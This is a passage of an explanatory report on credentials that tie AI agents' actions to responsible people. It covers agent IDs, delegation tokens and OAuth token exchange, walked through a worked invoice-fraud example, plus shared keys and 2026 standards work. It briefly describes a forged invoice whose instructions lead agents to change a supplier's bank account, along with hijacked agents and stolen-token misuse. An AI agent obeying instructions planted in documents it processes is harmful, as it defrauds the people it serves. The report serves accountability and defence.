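An anonymous credential is much less useful to investigators than a signature. If an agent with an anonymous credential attacked the pump maker's website, the site might learn which anchor had approved the agent. The police could ask that anchor for a list of its members, but the anchor could not tell them which member had visited the site. The police would have to rely on network addresses and the agent's behaviour.

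## Agent credentials that name the person responsible

A signed web request can lead an investigator to the company that runs an agent, but that company may have millions of customers. Researchers have proposed credentials that tie an agent's actions to a person or organisation that can be held responsible for them. These credentials could also cover systems that Web Bot Auth leaves out, such as a company's internal databases.

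### What an agent identifier attaches to

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system rather than to the model. An instance is roughly one user's session, with its own history. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them.

The identifier is a unique string, such as the system's name followed by a number for the instance. The rest of the ID can include the system's documentation, a record of earlier incidents, the name of the company running it, and the IDs of any agents that the instance started or that started it.

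Investigators would benefit most from the links between agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to make fraudulent phone calls, and the agent starts several others to share the work. The telephone company records the ID of each agent that calls, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace network addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time.

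Services, users and other agents that deal with an instance would receive its ID, and auditors or regulators could obtain it later. These parties would not all see the same information. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching the user's identity only when the stakes are high, and perhaps letting only government authorities read it.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this step identity binding. Somebody checks who a person or organisation is, then links that identity to an agent or its actions. Car registration works similarly, with a number plate on the car and the owner's name in a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the names of agents' users and reveal a name when there was good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

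The person named would not always bear all the blame, because a manager may have reviewed the agent's actions and an employer may have benefited from them. The paper leaves open who could ask for a name and which actions should be linked to a name. Linking every mouse click to a person is probably infeasible.

### Separate credentials for the user, the agent and the delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, designed credentials of this kind by extending two protocols that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives a token, a piece of data it presents with its requests. OpenID Connect, which many "sign in with Google" buttons use, adds a token with information about the user.

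| Credential | Who issues it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | The sign-in provider | Information about the user |
| Agent ID token | The sign-in provider, after the user registers the agent | The agent's identifier and, if needed, its capabilities and limits |
| Delegation token | The user, who signs it | References to the other two tokens, the agent's permissions and an expiry time |

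The delegation token shows that this user authorised this agent, whereas the user and agent tokens alone would show only that both parties exist. It refers to the other two tokens, so nobody can attach the permission to a different agent. Because the user signs it, they would also find it hard to deny having given permission.

A delegation token can include a summary of the agent's goal, which would give investigators evidence of how the user described the task. A dishonest user could still write a false summary, just as GTG-1002's operators lied in their prompts.

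South and colleagues argue that permissions should be exact rules about resources, such as read-only access to one folder. Ordinary software can enforce such rules even if a prompt injection has misled the agent. A language model could draft the rules from the user's plain-language instructions, and the user would check them. Investigators could then compare the agent's actions with the rules to judge whether it had exceeded its authority.

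### One changed record, traced through its tokens

Maria manages suppliers' accounts at the pump maker. She asks an invoice agent to process the month's invoices, one of which lists a new bank account for a supplier. The invoice agent asks a records agent to update the supplier's entry in the database, and the records agent does so. A week later, the supplier complains that it hasn't received payment.

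The pump maker uses token exchange, an OAuth extension that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *RFC 8693*. An agent sends the company's authorisation server a subject token, which represents the person it is acting for, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The server returns a new token that identifies both the person and the agent. The tokens below are simplified.

Maria signs in and permits the invoice agent to act for her. The server issues this token:

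```
{ "aud": "login.pumpmaker.example",
  "sub": "maria@pumpmaker.example",
  "scope": "suppliers.update",
  "may_act": { "sub": "invoice-agent:4821" } }
```

Here "aud" is the system meant to accept the token, "sub" is the person it concerns, "scope" is the permission, and "may_act" is the agent that may act for her. The invoice agent exchanges this token, together with its own actor token, for one it can send to the records agent:

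```
{ "aud": "records-agent.pumpmaker.example",
  "sub": "maria@pumpmaker.example",
  "scope": "suppliers.update",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent:4821" } }
```

The "act" field shows who is acting for Maria. The records agent makes a similar exchange and receives a token for the database:

```
{ "aud": "supplier-db.pumpmaker.example",
  "sub": "maria@pumpmaker.example",
  "scope": "suppliers.update",
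  "act": { "sub": "records-agent:117",
           "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent:4821" } } }
```

The outer actor is the agent making the request, and the inner one acted before it. If the database saves these fields with each change, investigators can see that instance 117 of the records agent, acting for Maria, changed the account number after a request from instance 4821 of the invoice agent. They can then open the transcript of instance 4821 and find the forged invoice.

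The fraudster who sent the invoice does not appear in the chain. Maria authorised the work but did not intend the theft, and the agents followed the instructions in the invoice. The chain is still useful because it leads to the forged invoice, which lists a bank account that the police can trace.

The standard treats earlier actors as "informational only". When the database decides whether to allow a change, it must consider only the current actor and the token's main fields, so earlier actors in the chain are recorded but don't affect the decision. The record's reliability also depends on the server that wrote it. If the records agent had asked for a token in its own name, the record would not include Maria or the invoice agent.

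Cancelling Maria's original token does not automatically cancel the tokens that agents have obtained with it. To stop the agents, the company may have to revoke each of those tokens or wait for it to expire.

### The same change with a shared key

Now suppose the pump maker gives one key, supplier-service, to all 12 of its agents and to three older scripts. The same change would leave much less evidence of who was responsible.

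| Log | With token exchange | With a shared key |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation server | Maria's permission and two exchanges | Nothing |
| Records agent | A request from invoice-agent:4821 for Maria | A request made with supplier-service |
| Database | A change by records-agent:117 for Maria, after invoice-agent:4821 | A change by supplier-service |

Investigators could trace the change only to the key. Any of the 15 programs that use the key could have made the change, and so could anyone who had copied it. Investigators might narrow the list by comparing the time and network address of the change with the agents' transcripts, if the company had kept them. Revoking the key would stop all 15 programs, so managers might hesitate to do it even while an intruder was still at work.

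Developers can also avoid delegation by letting an agent impersonate its user. If the invoice agent sends Maria's token without an actor token, the new token doesn't name the agent, and the database's log makes it look as if Maria made the change herself. This could be worse than a shared key, because a fraud investigator would have a plausible but innocent suspect.

*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards and research, finds that developers who use unmodified OAuth for agents must either let the agent impersonate a user or give it overly broad keys. Either choice destroys the accountability that made OAuth valuable.

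### Standards and products in 2026

Token exchange lets a server record a chain of agents, but companies have no common way to check one. *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format whose delegation chain a recipient could verify cryptographically. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 lacks shared rules for preserving, extending and validating a chain across several exchanges. Their six proposed formats differ in how much of the chain a recipient sees and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified.

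*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a related problem, which is that different kinds of token don't represent actors consistently. Both documents are early proposals to the IETF. According to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), participants at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco also held a preliminary session on tracing agents' delegation and interactions.

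The OpenID Foundation, the non-profit that maintains OpenID Connect, has mostly defined problems so far. Its October 2025 white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, has sections on agents that delegate to other agents and agents that serve several users at once. The foundation also has a community group on AI identity, but Biometric Update's *OpenID forms group to address silos between ID and identity communities* reports that the group will not draft formal standards. Part of the group advised the US government on agent security in March 2026, according to the foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026).

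That advice went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which has its own project on identity for agents inside organisations. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed applying existing identity standards to software and AI agents. NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on identifying, authorising and auditing agents, and on non-repudiation, meaning evidence that stops someone from later denying an action.

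The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which indicates interest but not use. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post on NIST's website that draws on the responses, describes many of the problems as ones identity systems have had for decades.

It is unclear how soon the project will produce a working example. Identiverse's listing refers to a planned demonstration, but *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, still leaves open whether a demonstration or something else would be best. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) The centre has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously.

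FusionAuth, which sells sign-in software, has already added RFC 8693 token exchange for agents that act on behalf of users. McConvey (2026) reports in *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* that GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and the sign-in standards body FIDO are among those working on ways to verify agents or obtain human approval.

### Attackers who do not register, steal credentials or run their own models

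A service can refuse agents that have no credentials, but an attacker who breaks in through a software flaw, as exploit_agent did, bypasses that check. Like Web Bot Auth, an ID scheme would probably not have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, whose agents were working through other people's accounts. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that services could limit how many requests unidentified agents make, but do not recommend shutting them out.

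Credentials matter more once an intruder is inside. If the pump maker's database accepts changes only with a token tied to a particular person and agent, the intruder has to obtain one, which gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. But an intruder who succeeds will appear in the log as Maria's agent. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to defend themselves, and they advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

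Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, which makes them easy to misuse. Jones and colleagues point out that if the authorisation server does not check which program is making the request, a thief can exchange a stolen token for others. A company can limit the damage by using tokens that expire within minutes. It can also use tokens that work only with a private key the agent holds, though an intruder who controls the agent's machine could use the key there.

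Attackers who run their own models, as BOSSAI's operator did, have no provider to give their agents IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automated service that would issue IDs to people who run agents themselves, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. This would keep honest hobbyists from losing access to services, but a criminal could get an ID too.

Certificates of good behaviour might even attract dishonest operators. Chan and colleagues cite research on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. Certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, apparently because untrustworthy sites had more reason to seek certification. An attacker's agent with an impressive certificate could also receive less scrutiny than an honest agent with none.

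### Legitimate agents that go wrong

These weaknesses matter less if the IDs are mainly meant for agents whose operators have nothing to hide. In another scenario from *IDs for AI Systems*, a shopping and media assistant malfunctions and starts sending spam to several services. Each service reports the agent's ID to the company running it. The company sees several complaints about one instance, stops it and tells the user. If one service had only revoked the agent's access, the agent could have kept spamming the others.

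Delegation chains could save a company's security team a lot of time. As an invented example, suppose the pump maker's team receives 200 alerts a month about unexpected changes, two caused by intruders and the rest by the company's own agents. If each alert takes two hours to investigate, the total is 400 hours. Now suppose that delegation chains lead analysts straight to the responsible person in 190 cases, and that each person can explain the change in six minutes. Those cases take 19 hours and the other ten take 20, for a total of 39 hours. Analysts could spend the time saved on real attacks, even if no attacker ever registered an agent.

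Analysts may clear an alert just because its chain is valid, which would also help an intruder with a stolen token. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that identity systems for agents establish who is making a request but not whether to allow it. Analysts therefore need to ask the person named about the particular change. Maria would say yes if they asked only whether she had told an agent to process invoices, but if they asked whether the supplier had really changed banks, she might check and discover the fraud.

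The case for these credentials is therefore good where operators are willing to cooperate and someone follows up on the records, but much weaker where the aim is to identify a determined attacker.

### Surveillance, cost and central control

A record that lets investigators trace an agent also lets others track its user. South and colleagues acknowledge that a sign-in provider such as Google could see which services a person's agents visit and build a detailed profile of that person. Chan and colleagues add that hackers could steal the records and governments could force companies to hand them over. Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers who need an agent's help.

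Providers can make it harder for services to track users by giving an agent a different pseudonym at each one. This has much the same drawback for investigators as anonymous credentials, but the company that issued the pseudonyms could still connect them and track users itself. Another option is a verifiable credential, a signed statement that lets a user disclose only the necessary details without contacting the issuer each time.

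These credentials also burden people who have done nothing wrong. A user may have to sign in separately to every service an agent needs, which South and colleagues compare to setting up a new email program. Frequent requests for approval also tempt people to click "yes" without reading. If Maria did this, her permission would prove little about what she knew, even though her name was on every token.

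If major services required IDs, people who run their own agents might have to get those IDs from a few large companies or lose access. For this reason, Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. Services would still admit agents without IDs.

These objections are weaker inside an organisation. An employer already controls its staff's accounts and usually logs their use, though more detailed records could still be used to monitor them. The employer can also replace a shared key on one important database without waiting for an internet-wide standard.
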